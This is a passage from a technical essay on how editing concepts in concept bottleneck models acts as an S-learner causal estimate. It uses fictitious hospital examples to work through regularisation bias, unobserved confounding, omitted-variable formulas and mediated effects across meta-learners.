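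*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used a version that is effectively a concept bottleneck model, though the paper doesn't call it one. A language model predicts the four labels from the text, and a logistic regression maps the predicted labels to the classifier's output. The paper also cites Koh and colleagues and Künzel and colleagues as examples of explaining a model by manipulating its intermediate concepts.

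A third version, in *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024), subtracts the classifier's actual output on the original text rather than the regression's output on the original labels. The result therefore includes the regression's error on that text. If the regression gives a review a 0.70 chance of being positive and the classifier gives it 0.76, an edit that leaves the regression's output at 0.70 still gets an estimated effect of −0.06.

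In all three papers, the regression predicts the classifier's output instead of the real outcome, so it estimates the concept's effect on the prediction. A concept bottleneck model for 30-day mortality is trained on actual deaths, so editing a concept in it gives an S-learner estimate of the concept's effect on mortality.

*Concept-Based Learning in Heterogeneous Treatment Effect* combines the two fields in the opposite direction, by putting a concept bottleneck inside a CATE estimator. The concepts then describe which cases respond to a separate treatment. The paper presents this as the first unification of concept bottleneck models with causal effect estimation, which seems too strong given what Wu and colleagues had already built.

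### Where the match is loose

A study of a treatment effect usually has one treatment, and the researchers choose covariates that come before it. In a concept bottleneck model, each concept is the treatment when a user edits it. Effusion and atelectasis, for example, are each a covariate when a user edits the other. At most one of them can come before the other, so in at least one of the two edits, a covariate doesn't come before the treatment.

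People who build concept models choose concepts because they predict the outcome, because users understand them, or because a dataset has labels for them. None of these reasons involves adjustment, so the unedited concepts include the confounders only by luck.

Künzel and colleagues also assume that the treatment and covariates are recorded. A concept bottleneck model often has only predicted concepts, so the x in m(x, w) may describe the case incorrectly.

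None of this stops the S-learner's known errors from carrying over to concept edits.

### A penalty that halves the effect

The S-learner has a bias, called regularisation bias, even when ignorability, positivity and consistency all hold. Regularisation penalises large coefficients or lets the training algorithm select which inputs to use. The treatment is one of the S-learner's inputs, so training may shrink its contribution or drop it.

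Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, gives the simplest case. Suppose half of all cases have a certain concept, it is unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome, and it raises the risk of death by 0.02. Then Var(C) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and Cov(C, Y) = 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Ridge regression picks the intercept a and slope b that minimise

E[(Y − a − b·C)²] + λ·b²

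where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = Cov(C, Y) / (Var(C) + λ)

With no penalty, the slope is 0.005/0.25 = 0.02, which is the true effect. With λ = 0.25, it is 0.005/0.50 = 0.01, so an edit gives half the true effect. This example has no confounder, and more data would not reduce the bias as long as λ stayed at 0.25.

The penalty shrinks the effects of rare concepts more. If 2% of cases have the concept, its variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and the same penalty leaves only 0.0196/0.2696, or about 7%, of the effect. Developers can avoid this unequal shrinkage by dividing each concept by its standard deviation before training. Every concept then has a variance of 1, and if the concepts are uncorrelated, the penalty leaves the same fraction, 1/(1 + λ), of each effect.

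This matters less in larger datasets when the software weighs the penalty against the total error over all cases instead of the average error, as it often does. In that case, λ in the formula is the software's setting divided by the number of cases. A setting of 25 halves the estimated effect with 100 cases but reduces it by about 1% with 10,000. Wu and colleagues used the default logistic regression from scikit-learn, a popular Python library, which includes a penalty on squared coefficients. With thousands of reviews and only four concepts, the penalty probably shrank their estimates very little.

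The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients, can remove the effect entirely. If it minimises half the average squared error plus λ·|b|, the slope in the same example is (0.005 − λ)/0.25 for λ below 0.005. Once λ reaches 0.005, the slope is zero and editing the concept doesn't change the prediction.

*Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference (2026)* shows how this error reaches the average effect. It splits the estimate's error into a sampling part, which averages zero and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, and a systematic part caused by the penalty. The systematic part passes directly from the outcome model into the estimated effect.

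A developer who checks only predictive accuracy may not notice that the predictor has dropped a concept. At the hospital that records cancer, dropping the effusion concept from the best possible predictor raises the mean squared error by only about 0.00005, or less than 0.1 per cent, but every edit of the effusion would then show an effect of 0 instead of 0.02.

### When the penalty falls on the confounder

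The S-learner's bias was towards zero in the example above, where the concept was unrelated to everything else, and people often describe the bias that way. When concepts are correlated, a penalty can also make an effect look too large.

Suppose we fit a ridge regression to both concepts at the same hospital, with unlimited data and the same λ for each coefficient. The concepts then make the following contributions to the risk of death, where the values at λ = 0 are the true ones.

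| λ | Effusion | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.129 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.018 |

A light penalty of 0.05 increases the apparent effect of the effusion by more than half. The penalty shrinks the cancer coefficient, and part of the risk due to cancer moves into the effusion coefficient because the two conditions occur together. Only a heavy penalty brings the effusion coefficient below its true value. Ignorability holds because the hospital has recorded the confounder, but the fitted model adjusts for it only partly.

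*Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation (2016)* named this problem regularization-induced confounding. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference (2017)* discusses an exact formula for the bias in a linear model with a Gaussian prior on the coefficients, the Bayesian counterpart of ridge regression. The terms that cause the bias tend to be near zero when treatment is randomised. They matter most when the covariates largely determine the outcome and the treatment adds little, which describes the effusion well.

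### Trees that never split on the treatment

A decision tree predicts by splitting the cases on one variable at a time. Wherever a tree has not split on the treatment, m(x, 1) and m(x, 0) are the same number, so the estimated effect is zero. A random forest averages many trees. If one tree in ten splits on the treatment and gives an estimate of 0.20, while the other nine don't split on the treatment, the forest's estimate is 0.02.

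Künzel and colleagues found a clear case in a field experiment on prejudice. Canvassers in Miami talked with people at their doors for ten minutes, either about transgender people or, for the placebo group, about recycling. The final sample had 501 people and 26 baseline covariates. The researchers who ran the experiment estimated that the conversations raised tolerance by 0.22 on their scale, with a standard error of 0.072. An S-learner with random forests gave a much lower average effect, and almost none of its individual estimates differed significantly from zero. The T-learner and X-learner, two other meta-learners, gave much higher averages.

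Hidden confounding can't easily explain the difference, since households received one conversation or the other at random. When Künzel and colleagues grew a forest of 100,000 trees on these data, the trees very rarely split on the treatment. People's earlier attitudes predicted the outcome much better. In the placebo group, the baseline covariates explained about 77% of the variance in the outcome.

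The problem disappeared in a second experiment, which covered 229,461 registered voters in Michigan. Some of them received a mailing that promised to publicise their turnout to their neighbours. With so many people and only seven covariates, the S-learner and T-learner produced nearly the same estimates, with a correlation of 0.99. *Bayesian X-Learner (2026)* likewise says that both converge on the true effect as data accumulate, and that the S-learner has trouble when the treatment only weakly predicts the outcome.

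The problem gets worse with more covariates. Caron and colleagues explain that BART, which adds up many small decision trees, becomes more likely to leave the treatment out of a tree as the number of covariates grows. In a concept model with 112 bird attributes, such a tree would have 111 variables to choose from besides the attribute a user might edit.

Künzel and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. The S-learner did very well when the treatment had no effect on anybody, because ignoring the treatment is then correct. When the outcomes with and without treatment followed unrelated functions, the S-learner was often biased towards zero and the T-learner did especially well, although the gap in accuracy was small in those simulations. So the bias towards zero helps when a concept is irrelevant and hurts when its effect is weak but real. A user who sees no change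 after an edit can't tell from the edit alone whether the concept is irrelevant or has a weak effect.

### Learners that keep the treatment separate

Other meta-learners avoid treating the treatment as one input among many:

- The T-learner fits one model to the cases with the treatment and another to the cases without it. It estimates the effect as the difference between the two models' predictions.
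- The X-learner starts with the same two models and uses them to fill in each case's missing potential outcome, which gives an imputed effect for every case. It then regresses these effects on the covariates separately in the treated and untreated groups, and takes a weighted average of the two results.
- The R-learner predicts the outcome and the treatment from the covariates alone and keeps the residuals, meaning the differences between actual and predicted values. It then looks for the effect function that, multiplied by the treatment residual, comes closest to the outcome residual.
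- The DR-learner, short for "doubly robust", corrects the effect from an outcome model with the model's own errors and the propensity score, which gives a pseudo-outcome for every case. It then regresses the pseudo-outcomes on the covariates.

All four remedy the S-learner's bias in the sense that a penalty on the outcome model can no longer drop the treatment. The T-learner does this by not using the treatment as an input to either of its models. But those models are penalized separately, and *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) points out that two models fitted independently can differ for reasons unrelated to the treatment, which creates spurious variation in the estimated effect.

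Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with ten treated cases, many untreated ones and a true effect of 1 for everybody. An analyst fits a straight line to the treated cases and a function with jumps to the untreated ones. Both fits are sensible, but the difference between them, which is the estimated effect, has jumps that the true effect lacks. Their X-learner can smooth these out because its second stage models the effect directly. It did much better than the S-learner and T-learner in a simulation where only 1% of cases received the treatment.

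The DR-learner's correction is easiest to see with numbers. Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2023), in *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous causal effects*, give the pseudo-outcome for a case with outcome y. In the notation used here, with e(x) for the propensity score, it is

m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) + (y − m(x, w)) · (w − e(x)) / (e(x)(1 − e(x)))

If the death rates in the ridge example are 0.07 with the concept and 0.05 without it, the halved slope gives predictions of 0.065 and 0.055, a difference of only 0.01. Cases with the concept die more often than predicted, by 0.005 on average, and their multiplier is 0.5/0.25 = 2, so the correction adds 0.01. Cases without it die less often than predicted by the same amount, and their multiplier is −2, so the correction also adds 0.01. The pseudo-outcomes therefore average 0.02 in both groups, which is the true effect.

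This works perfectly because the example uses the true propensity score. Hines and colleagues explain that the remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the propensity score and the outcome model, so an accurate estimate of one can make up for a less accurate estimate of the other.

Penalties in the final regression can still hide differences in effect between cases. *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings (2026)* counted how often each learner returned the same effect for every case in its simulations. This happened most often in complex settings and when the treatment groups were very unequal in size, particularly with R-learners and with DR-learners that used the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. Such a model can get the average effect roughly right but fail to show that the fluid harms some patients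 more than others.

Comparisons between learners haven't found one that is always best. Okasa reviews a simulation study by Knaus and co-authors in which no method was best throughout, but methods that modelled both the outcome and the treatment were more robust, and the DR-learner and R-learner did especially well. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests (2026)* draws on other simulations to recommend the X-learner and R-learner. *Bayesian X-Learner* cites an argument by Curth and van der Schaar that much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. In Okasa's own simulations, with up to 32,000 cases, fitting the preliminary models and the effect on separate parts of the data reduced bias in large samples, but using all the data for both was better in small ones.

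For concept models, the obstacle to using learners other than the S-learner is mostly practical. An S-learner needs one outcome predictor for all 112 bird attributes, while a T-learner would need two for each attribute, or 224 in total. The X-, R- and DR-learners also need a separate analysis for every concept that someone might edit. That extra work is worthwhile when a concept's real contribution is weak and the model can use many other concepts, but these learners still rely on ignorability, as the S-learner does.

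## How an unobserved confounder biases the estimate

Regularisation bias comes from fitting the outcome predictor with a penalty, so a lighter penalty reduces it. An unobserved confounder causes an error that remains even when the fit is perfect. To isolate this error, suppose the outcome predictor has unlimited training data and no penalty, so it learns the exact average outcome for every combination of concepts.

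### Splitting an edit into effect and bias

Write C for the edited concept and x for the values of the other concepts, which serve as the recorded covariates. With unlimited data, an edit gives

f(1, x) − f(0, x) = E[Y | C = 1, x] − E[Y | C = 0, x]

By consistency, the outcome of a case that has the concept is Y(1), and the outcome of a case that lacks it is Y(0). The right-hand side is therefore

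E[Y(1) | C = 1, x] − E[Y(0) | C = 0, x]

The true effect is E[Y(1) | x] − E[Y(0) | x], which averages over all cases with the same x, whatever their value of C. Adding and subtracting these two averages gives

f(1, x) − f(0, x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x] + {E[Y(1) | C = 1, x] − E[Y(1) | x]} − {E[Y(0) | C = 0, x] − E[Y(0) | x]}

The first term on the right is the effect the user wants. The first pair of braces gives how much worse than average the patients who really have an effusion would do if every patient had one. The second pair gives how much worse than average the patients who really have none would do if nobody had one. If those patients are healthier than average, the second pair is negative, and subtracting it makes the edit's result larger.

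*Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) uses the same identity with the sign reversed, because it subtracts the observed difference from the true effect. In the paper's example, half of all patients look after their health and tend to seek treatment, while the other half neglect both. The treated patients would be healthier than average with or without the treatment, so comparing them with untreated patients overstates the treatment's benefit.

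Under ignorability, both pairs of braces are zero. When ignorability fails, their relative size depends on how common the concept is. The first pair equals the share of cases without the concept times the gap in Y(1) between cases with and without it. Subtracting the second pair adds the share of cases with the concept times the same gap in Y(0). At the hospital that deleted its cancer column, both gaps are 0.20 × (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.06, and 20% of patients have an effusion. The pairs therefore contribute 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048 and 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012, which sum to 0.06, the difference between the edit's estimate of 0.08 and the true effect of 0.02.

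### Heart failure outside the concept list

A second fictitious hospital has rounder numbers and a larger bias. Its model has one concept, pleural effusion (C), so there are no other concepts to hold fixed. Half of the patients have severe heart failure (U), which is not a concept. Heart failure makes fluid collect around the lungs, so 80% of the patients with it have an effusion, compared with 20% of the others. The risk of death is

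0.1 + 0.1·C + 0.4·U

Among 10,000 patients, the expected numbers are:

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and heart failure | 4,000 | 2,400 | 0.60 |
| Effusion only | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Heart failure only | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 4,000 | 400 | 0.10 |

The outcome predictor receives only the effusion concept. It learns a risk of 2,600/5,000 = 0.52 for patients with an effusion and 900/5,000 = 0.18 for those without. Switching the concept off therefore lowers the predicted risk by 0.34.

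Draining every effusion would not cure anybody's heart failure. Half of the patients would still have it, so

E[Y | do(C = 1)] = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40

E[Y | do(C = 0)] = 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30

The true effect is 0.10, but the edit's estimate is more than three times as large. The identity accounts for the difference. The expression in the first pair of braces is 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12 and the one in the second is 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12, so the bias is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24.

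If the hospital adds heart failure to the concepts, the outcome predictor learns all four death rates. Editing the effusion then gives the correct effect, 0.10, both for a patient with heart failure (0.60 − 0.50) and for a patient without it (0.20 − 0.10).

### The omitted-variable formula

The same bias follows from a textbook formula for regressions that leave out a variable. For a concept with two values, f(1) − f(0) equals Cov(C, Y)/Var(C), the slope from a regression of Y on C alone. Substituting the risk equation for Y gives

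f(1) − f(0) = 0.1 + 0.4 × Cov(C, U)/Var(C)

The second term, the bias, is the confounder's effect on the outcome multiplied by the slope from regressing the confounder on the concept. Here Cov(C, U) = 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 and Var(C) = 0.25, so the slope is 0.6 and the bias is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Because both variables are yes-or-no, the slope is the difference in heart-failure rates between patients with and without an effusion, 0.8 − 0.2.

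This form of the formula assumes that heart failure adds the same risk for every patient. Suppose instead that having both conditions adds a further 0.2 to a patient's risk. The edit then gives 0.68 − 0.18 = 0.50, while the true average effect is 0.20. The identity with the braces still holds unchanged, and the pairs now contribute 0.18 and 0.12.

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended the omitted-variable formula to flexible machine-learning models. They call the regression without the confounder "short" and the regression with it "long". In the version for models where the treatment adds a constant effect, the size of the bias is a product of four factors:

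|ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

- C_Y is the square root of the share of the leftover variance in the outcome that the confounder explains, where "leftover" means what remains after the short regression.
- C_D depends in a similar way on the share of the leftover variance in the treatment that the confounder explains. If that share is R², C_D is the square root of R²/(1 − R²).
- S is the square root of the leftover variance in the outcome divided by the leftover variance in the treatment. It is the only factor that an analyst can estimate from the records.
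- ρ is the correlation between the errors that leaving out the confounder causes in the outcome regression and in the weights that the estimate gives to each case.

In the heart-failure example, U explains about 13% of the leftover variance in death and 36% of the variance in effusions. Multiplying the factors gives 1 × 0.359 × 0.75 × 0.891 = 0.24. So a confounder can more than triple the apparent effect while explaining only about an eighth of the leftover variance in the outcome.

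The factor ρ matters because a hidden variable can strongly affect both the concept and the outcome without biasing the estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example where U follows a standard normal distribution, the treatment is D = U² and the outcome is Y = θD + U. U completely determines D and explains all the variation in Y that D does not. But a high value of D is equally likely to come from a large positive or a large negative value of U. The direct contributions of U to Y therefore cancel on average, so ρ is zero and the regression gives the correct θ.

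### The direction of the bias

In the simple formula, the sign of the bias is the sign of the confounder's association with the concept times the sign of its effect on the outcome. Heart failure is positively associated with effusions and raises the risk of death, so the bias is positive.

A negative bias can reverse the apparent effect. For example, the concept could be "previous lung surgery", which a radiologist can recognise from surgical clips, instead of effusion, and the confounder could be frailty instead of heart failure. Half of all patients are frail. Surgeons avoid operating on frail patients, so only 20% of them have had the surgery, compared with 80% of the others. If the surgery adds 0.1 to the risk of death and frailty adds 0.4, the bias is −0.24. Adding the surgery concept then changes the prediction by 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14, so the surgery appears to lower the risk of death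 when it actually raises it.

A confounder that is negatively associated with both the treatment and the outcome biases the estimated effect upward. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators* (Okita, 2026) describes such a case, in which the concepts are pieces of mathematical knowledge and the outcome is whether a language model solves a problem. On a hard problem, a model is less likely to use a given concept and less likely to get the right answer. A comparison across problems therefore overstates how much the concept helps, and Okita expresses this bias with the omitted-variable formula.

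Okita instead prompts the model to assume mastery of a concept and compares its success on the same problem with and without that prompt, so the problem's difficulty can't explain the difference. Across 67 problems, the concept with the highest estimated effect raised the success rate by 0.219, compared with 0.039 for an unrelated concept. Some of that gap probably comes from choosing the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Each concept had only ten prompted answers per problem, so the standard error of each success rate is roughly 0.15.

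A confounder may raise one potential outcome and lower the other. Aloui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders*, simulated a hidden confounder U that makes treatment more likely, adds 3U to the outcome with treatment and subtracts 0.6U from the outcome without it. They simulated 1,000 cases and fitted one straight line to the treated cases and another to the untreated ones. Both lines missed the true potential outcomes.

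We can use the identity to calculate the bias in their simulation when the recorded covariate is 1, where the true effect is −8. The average U is about 0.52 among treated cases and −0.70 among untreated ones, so the first term in braces is 3 × 0.52 ≈ 1.55 and the second is −0.6 × −0.70 ≈ 0.42. The bias is therefore about 1.55 − 0.42 = 1.13, and the estimated effect approaches −6.9. The two terms partly cancel here, whereas they add up in the heart-failure example.

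### More patients and better predictions

The heart-failure bias of 0.24 would remain even with unlimited data, so collecting more patients can't remove it. A larger sample only reduces the uncertainty around the estimate of 0.34. With 40 patients, a 95% confidence interval would typically be 0.34 ± 0.28, which includes the true effect of 0.10. With 100,000 patients, it would be about 0.34 ± 0.006 and would almost certainly exclude the true effect.

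Kallus and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a large observational study of hormone replacement therapy and a smaller randomised trial reached opposite conclusions. The two studies covered different populations, so confounding may not fully explain the disagreement, but the observational study's larger sample did not prevent it.

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, found another error in concept models that does not vanish with more data. In their simulation, a hidden variable distorted both the image features and the concept labels, and the ordinary two-stage model did not recover the undistorted concepts no matter how many examples it had. They call this variable a confounder, but it isn't an unobserved confounder in the sense used here because it is independent of the outcome.

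Measuring predictive accuracy doesn't reveal the bias either. The model with only the effusion concept is perfectly calibrated. For example, it predicts a risk of 0.52 for patients with an effusion, and 52% of them die. Its mean squared error is 0.199, the lowest possible for a model that uses only that concept. A model that predicted 0.40 for patients with an effusion and 0.30 for those without would give the correct effect when edited, but its mean squared error would be 0.213. A developer who compared the two models' errors on held-out patients would choose the one with the biased effect.

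Adding a concept can improve the predictions while making the bias worse. Suppose half of the patients have recently had chest surgery, which raises the chance of an effusion by 0.3 but affects survival only through effusions. Surgery is unrelated to heart failure, and the overall rates of effusion stay at 80% with heart failure and 20% without. If the developer adds surgery as a concept, the mean squared error falls slightly, from 0.199 to 0.197, because an effusion without recent surgery is stronger evidence of heart failure. For the same reason, among patients with the same surgical history, the heart-failure rate differs by 0.66 between those with and without an effusion, compared with 0.60 among all patients. The bias rises to 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.264, and editing the effusion gives 0.364.

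In Chernozhukov and colleagues' terms, surgery explains some of the variation in effusions, so less variation is left for estimating the effect, and the confounder accounts for a larger share of it. Concepts that predict the outcome tend to help by limiting how large the bias can be, but concepts that mainly predict the edited concept can increase the bias.

### The same answer from every meta-learner

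Replacing the S-learner with another meta-learner leaves the bias exactly where it was. In the heart-failure example, with unlimited data and no penalty, the calculations are:

| Learner | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner | One model's predictions with and without an effusion: 0.52 − 0.18 | 0.34 |
| T-learner | Predictions of two separate models: 0.52 − 0.18 | 0.34 |
| X-learner | Imputed effects average 0.34 among patients with an effusion and 0.34 among the rest | 0.34 |
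| R-learner | Outcome residuals average ±0.17 and treatment residuals are ±0.5: 0.17/0.5 | 0.34 |
| DR-learner | 0.52 − 0.18, plus a correction that averages zero | 0.34 |

For example, the X-learner fills in the missing potential outcome of each patient with an effusion with the average outcome of patients without one, 0.18. This is far too low, because most patients with an effusion have heart failure and would die at a rate of 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.42 even if the fluid had never collected. Modelling the effect directly in a second stage doesn't help, because the imputed effects are already wrong.

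A general argument covers learners that aren't in the table. As with the hospital that deleted its cancer column, another hospital could have the same records but no hidden cause, and 0.34 would be the true effect there. Any method that finds the true effect there must also converge to 0.34 here, because the data are the same. Kallus and colleagues similarly note in their proof that a method that would find the CATE without hidden confounding still converges when there is some, but to the difference in observed averages.

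An unobserved confounder also biases the DR-learner, or doubly robust learner. *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) explains that its estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the truth, if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct. That guarantee protects against fitting the wrong kind of model to the right covariates, but not against a missing confounder. Here both models fit the observed data perfectly, with average outcomes of 0.52 and 0.18 and an overall effusion probability of 0.5, and the estimate is still 0.52 − 0.18 = 0.34.

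The correction would work if the hospital knew each patient's true probability of an effusion, which is 0.8 with heart failure and 0.2 without. With these probabilities, the DR-learner's correction averages −0.24, and the estimate becomes 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10. But the hospital could only know each patient's probability if it also knew which patients have heart failure.

### When the confounder is on record

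Papers on meta-learners often say that these methods handle confounding, which is true if the confounder is among the covariates. Künzel and colleagues tested confounding in a simulation with 20 features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One feature, x₁, affects both the treatment and the outcome, and the true treatment effect is zero for everyone. None of the learners performed significantly worse because of the confounding. A footnote in the paper defines confounding as coming from an unobserved covariate, but every learner in this simulation receives x₁.

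If an analyst deleted x₁, every learner would converge to an effect of −0.33 instead of zero. The untreated outcome in the simulation is 2x₁ − 1, and the propensity score formula implies that x₁ averages 0.417 among treated cases and 0.583 among untreated ones. Their average outcomes therefore differ by 2 × (0.417 − 0.583) = −0.33. The other 19 features are independent of x₁, so they can't make up for its absence.

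When the confounder is observed, the choice of learner matters again. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for General Responses* (Gao and Hastie, 2021) gives an example in which the outcome is x₁² plus noise with or without treatment, so the true effect is zero. High values of x₁ make treatment more likely. A T-learner that fits a straight line to each group gets an upward slope for the treated cases and a downward slope for the untreated ones, because the two groups cover different parts of the curve. The difference between the lines is far from zero, and more data doesn't fix it.

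An R-learner that also predicts the outcome with a straight line, but has the correct propensity score, converges to zero. Its error in predicting the outcome depends only on x₁. The treatment residual is the part of the treatment that x₁ can't predict, so it is uncorrelated with any such error. But the residual can be correlated with an unrecorded confounder. At the hospital, the treatment residual, C − 0.5, has a covariance of 0.06 with the risk from heart failure, 0.4·U. Dividing by the residual's variance, 0.25, gives the same bias of 0.24.

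### A penalty that cancels the bias by accident

Regularisation bias and confounding bias can offset each other. In the heart-failure example, Cov(C, Y) is 0.085, so the ridge slope is 0.085/(0.25 + λ). With no penalty the slope is 0.34, which is 0.24 above the true effect of 0.10 because of the confounder. At λ = 0.60 the penalty removes that 0.24, and the slope is 0.085/0.85 = 0.10.

Nothing in the records would lead a developer to choose a penalty of 0.60. A developer who tuned the penalty for predictive accuracy on plenty of data would choose a value close to zero and get an estimate of about 0.34. Even with a penalty of 0.60, a larger dataset could make the estimate worse if the software's penalty weakens as cases accumulate. Replacing this S-learner with an unpenalised T-learner would remove the regularisation bias but make the estimate worse, moving it from 0.10 to 0.34.

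The two biases also cannot cancel when the confounder has reversed the sign of the slope. In the lung-surgery example, the unpenalised slope is −0.14 and the true effect is 0.10. A ridge penalty moves the slope towards zero but never past it, so it cannot reach 0.10. The two biases therefore need separate checks. A user can vary the penalty to see whether an edit's result changes, but a result that stays the same may still be confounded.

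### Visible in the image but missing from the concepts

Whether a confounder counts as unobserved depends on what the outcome predictor receives. Heart failure often enlarges the heart, so a chest X-ray may show signs of it. But the outcome predictor in a concept bottleneck model receives only the concepts, not the image. If the only concept is effusion, the model can't adjust for heart failure, and the edit still gives 0.34.

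*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) calls a concept list incomplete if knowing every listed concept still leaves some uncertainty about the outcome, and treats such lists as the realistic case. In the paper's setting, an ideal model could read both the listed and the missing concepts from the image, but the training data label only the listed ones.

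Omitting a concept from the list causes confounding only if that concept affects the outcome and is associated with the edited concept among cases that match on the other listed concepts. For example, if a curved spine raises the risk of death but is unrelated to effusions, omitting it would not bias the estimated effect of editing effusion, although including it would improve the predictions. The same list can therefore be adequate for editing one concept and inadequate for editing another.

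Verghese and colleagues found that incomplete lists went with more "intervention harm", which they define as an increase in prediction error after a user corrects concepts to their true values. This is a different problem from a biased effect estimate. Suppose the concept predictor at the heart-failure hospital gets the effusion wrong at random for 10% of patients. Correcting them lowers the mean squared error from 0.210 to 0.199, so the corrections are harmless by this definition. A what-if edit in the same model still overstates the effect of the fluid by 0.24.

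Adding a visible sign of the missing cause can reduce the bias without eliminating it. Suppose the hospital adds the concept "enlarged heart", which is present in 90% of patients with heart failure and 10% of the others, and is otherwise unrelated to effusions and death. Among patients with an enlarged heart, 97% of those with an effusion have heart failure, compared with 69% of those without one. The remaining bias is 0.4 × (0.97 − 0.69) = 0.11, about half of what it was before the concept was added, and the edit gives an estimate of 0.21.

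Some models give the missing information another route to the outcome predictor. The hybrid models that Verghese and colleagues studied add learned variables that have no labels and stay fixed during an edit. If these variables captured heart failure exactly and contained nothing about effusions, an edit would give 0.10, but training for accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will.

Gao and Chen point out that in models that explain a text classifier, a back-door path can run from a recorded concept to the classifier's output through an unrecorded one. For example, if restaurants with bad food also tend to have bad service, a regression without the service label attributes part of the effect of service to food. They tested this by hiding one or two of the four concepts in the restaurant reviews and comparing the estimated effects with the changes in the classifier's output after people rewrote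 the reviews.

In eight of nine comparisons, covering three classifiers and three measures of error, the S-learner's error was larger with two hidden concepts than with one. Measured by straight-line distance, it rose from 1.10 to 1.29 for the language model BERT and from 0.90 to 0.95 for Llama 3. Confounding is probably only part of the reason, because the S-learner's estimates also include the regression's own error, which grows with each hidden concept. The total error would therefore increase even if food and service were unrelated.

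## Concepts that change when the edited concept changes

If the edited concept causes other concepts, the edit misses part of a real intervention's effect because it holds those concepts fixed. This happens even when no confounder is hidden.

### Direct and total effects

A third fictitious hospital has a model with two concepts, pleural effusion (C1) and a collapsed lung (C2). Half of the patients have an effusion. The fluid can make a lung collapse, so 90% of the patients with an effusion have a collapsed lung, compared with 30% of the others. The risk of death is

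0.1 + 0.2·C1 + 0.3·C2

There are no hidden common causes, and the outcome predictor has learned this equation exactly.

Editing the effusion from 1 to 0 lowers the predicted risk by 0.20, whatever value the model has for the lung. Draining every effusion would lower the risk further, because fewer lungs would be collapsed:

E[Y | do(C1 = 1)] = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57

E[Y | do(C1 = 0)] = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.19

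The difference, 0.38, is the total effect of the effusion. The fluid adds 0.20 directly and 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.18 by collapsing lungs.

The 0.20 from the edit is only a controlled direct effect, with C2 held at a chosen value. This is the right figure for a patient whose lung is too scarred to re-expand. But for most patients, a doctor deciding whether to drain the fluid needs the total effect.

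The direct effect may also depend on the value at which C2 is held. Suppose having both conditions adds another 0.1 to the risk. The edit then gives 0.20 for a patient without a collapsed lung and 0.30 for a patient with one. The total effect is 0.47, so no fixed correction turns the edit's result into the total effect for both patients.

Even the estimate of the direct effect is wrong if an unrecorded tumour can also collapse a lung and kill the patient. The fluid and the tumour can then both cause the collapsed lung, so holding it fixed creates the same kind of bias as adding the bedside film did, and the edit understates the fluid's harm.

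### Correcting a mistake and asking "what if"

Which other concepts should change depends on why the user is editing. When a doctor corrects a wrong concept value, the correction is evidence about the patient's actual state, so the model should update its estimates of every related concept, including the causes of the corrected one. When a user asks a "what if" question, the edit represents a hypothetical action on the concept. Such an action does not alter the concept's causes, so only its effects should change.

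Editing the collapsed lung shows the difference. Suppose a film is so blurred that the model falls back on the hospital's averages, a 50% chance of an effusion and a 60% chance of a collapsed lung. A doctor then examines the patient and corrects the lung concept. By Bayes' rule,

P(C1 = 1 | C2 = 1) = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75

P(C1 = 1 | C2 = 0) = 0.05/0.40 = 0.125

The risk of death is therefore 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.55 if the lung has collapsed and 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.125 if it hasn't, a difference of 0.425.

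If the doctor could collapse or re-inflate the lung without touching the fluid, the chance of an effusion would stay at 50% either way. The risk would be 0.50 with the lung collapsed and 0.20 with it inflated, a difference of 0.30. The extra 0.125 in the correction arises because the state of the lung is evidence about the fluid.

The two uses give the same answer, 0.38, when a user edits the effusion, because no other concept causes it. They also give the same answer when a user edits the lung if the film clearly shows whether there is fluid, because the doctor's correction then reveals nothing new about the fluid.

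A plain concept bottleneck model makes no distinction. With the blurred film, it gives 0.20 for the effusion and 0.30 for the lung. The 0.30 is correct for the "what if" question about the lung, but the model's other answers are too small.

### Updating along correlations

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) describes a model designed for corrections. In the paper's example, a user corrects a bird's main colour to yellow. The chance of a yellow crown should then also rise, which would strengthen the prediction that the bird is a yellow warbler.

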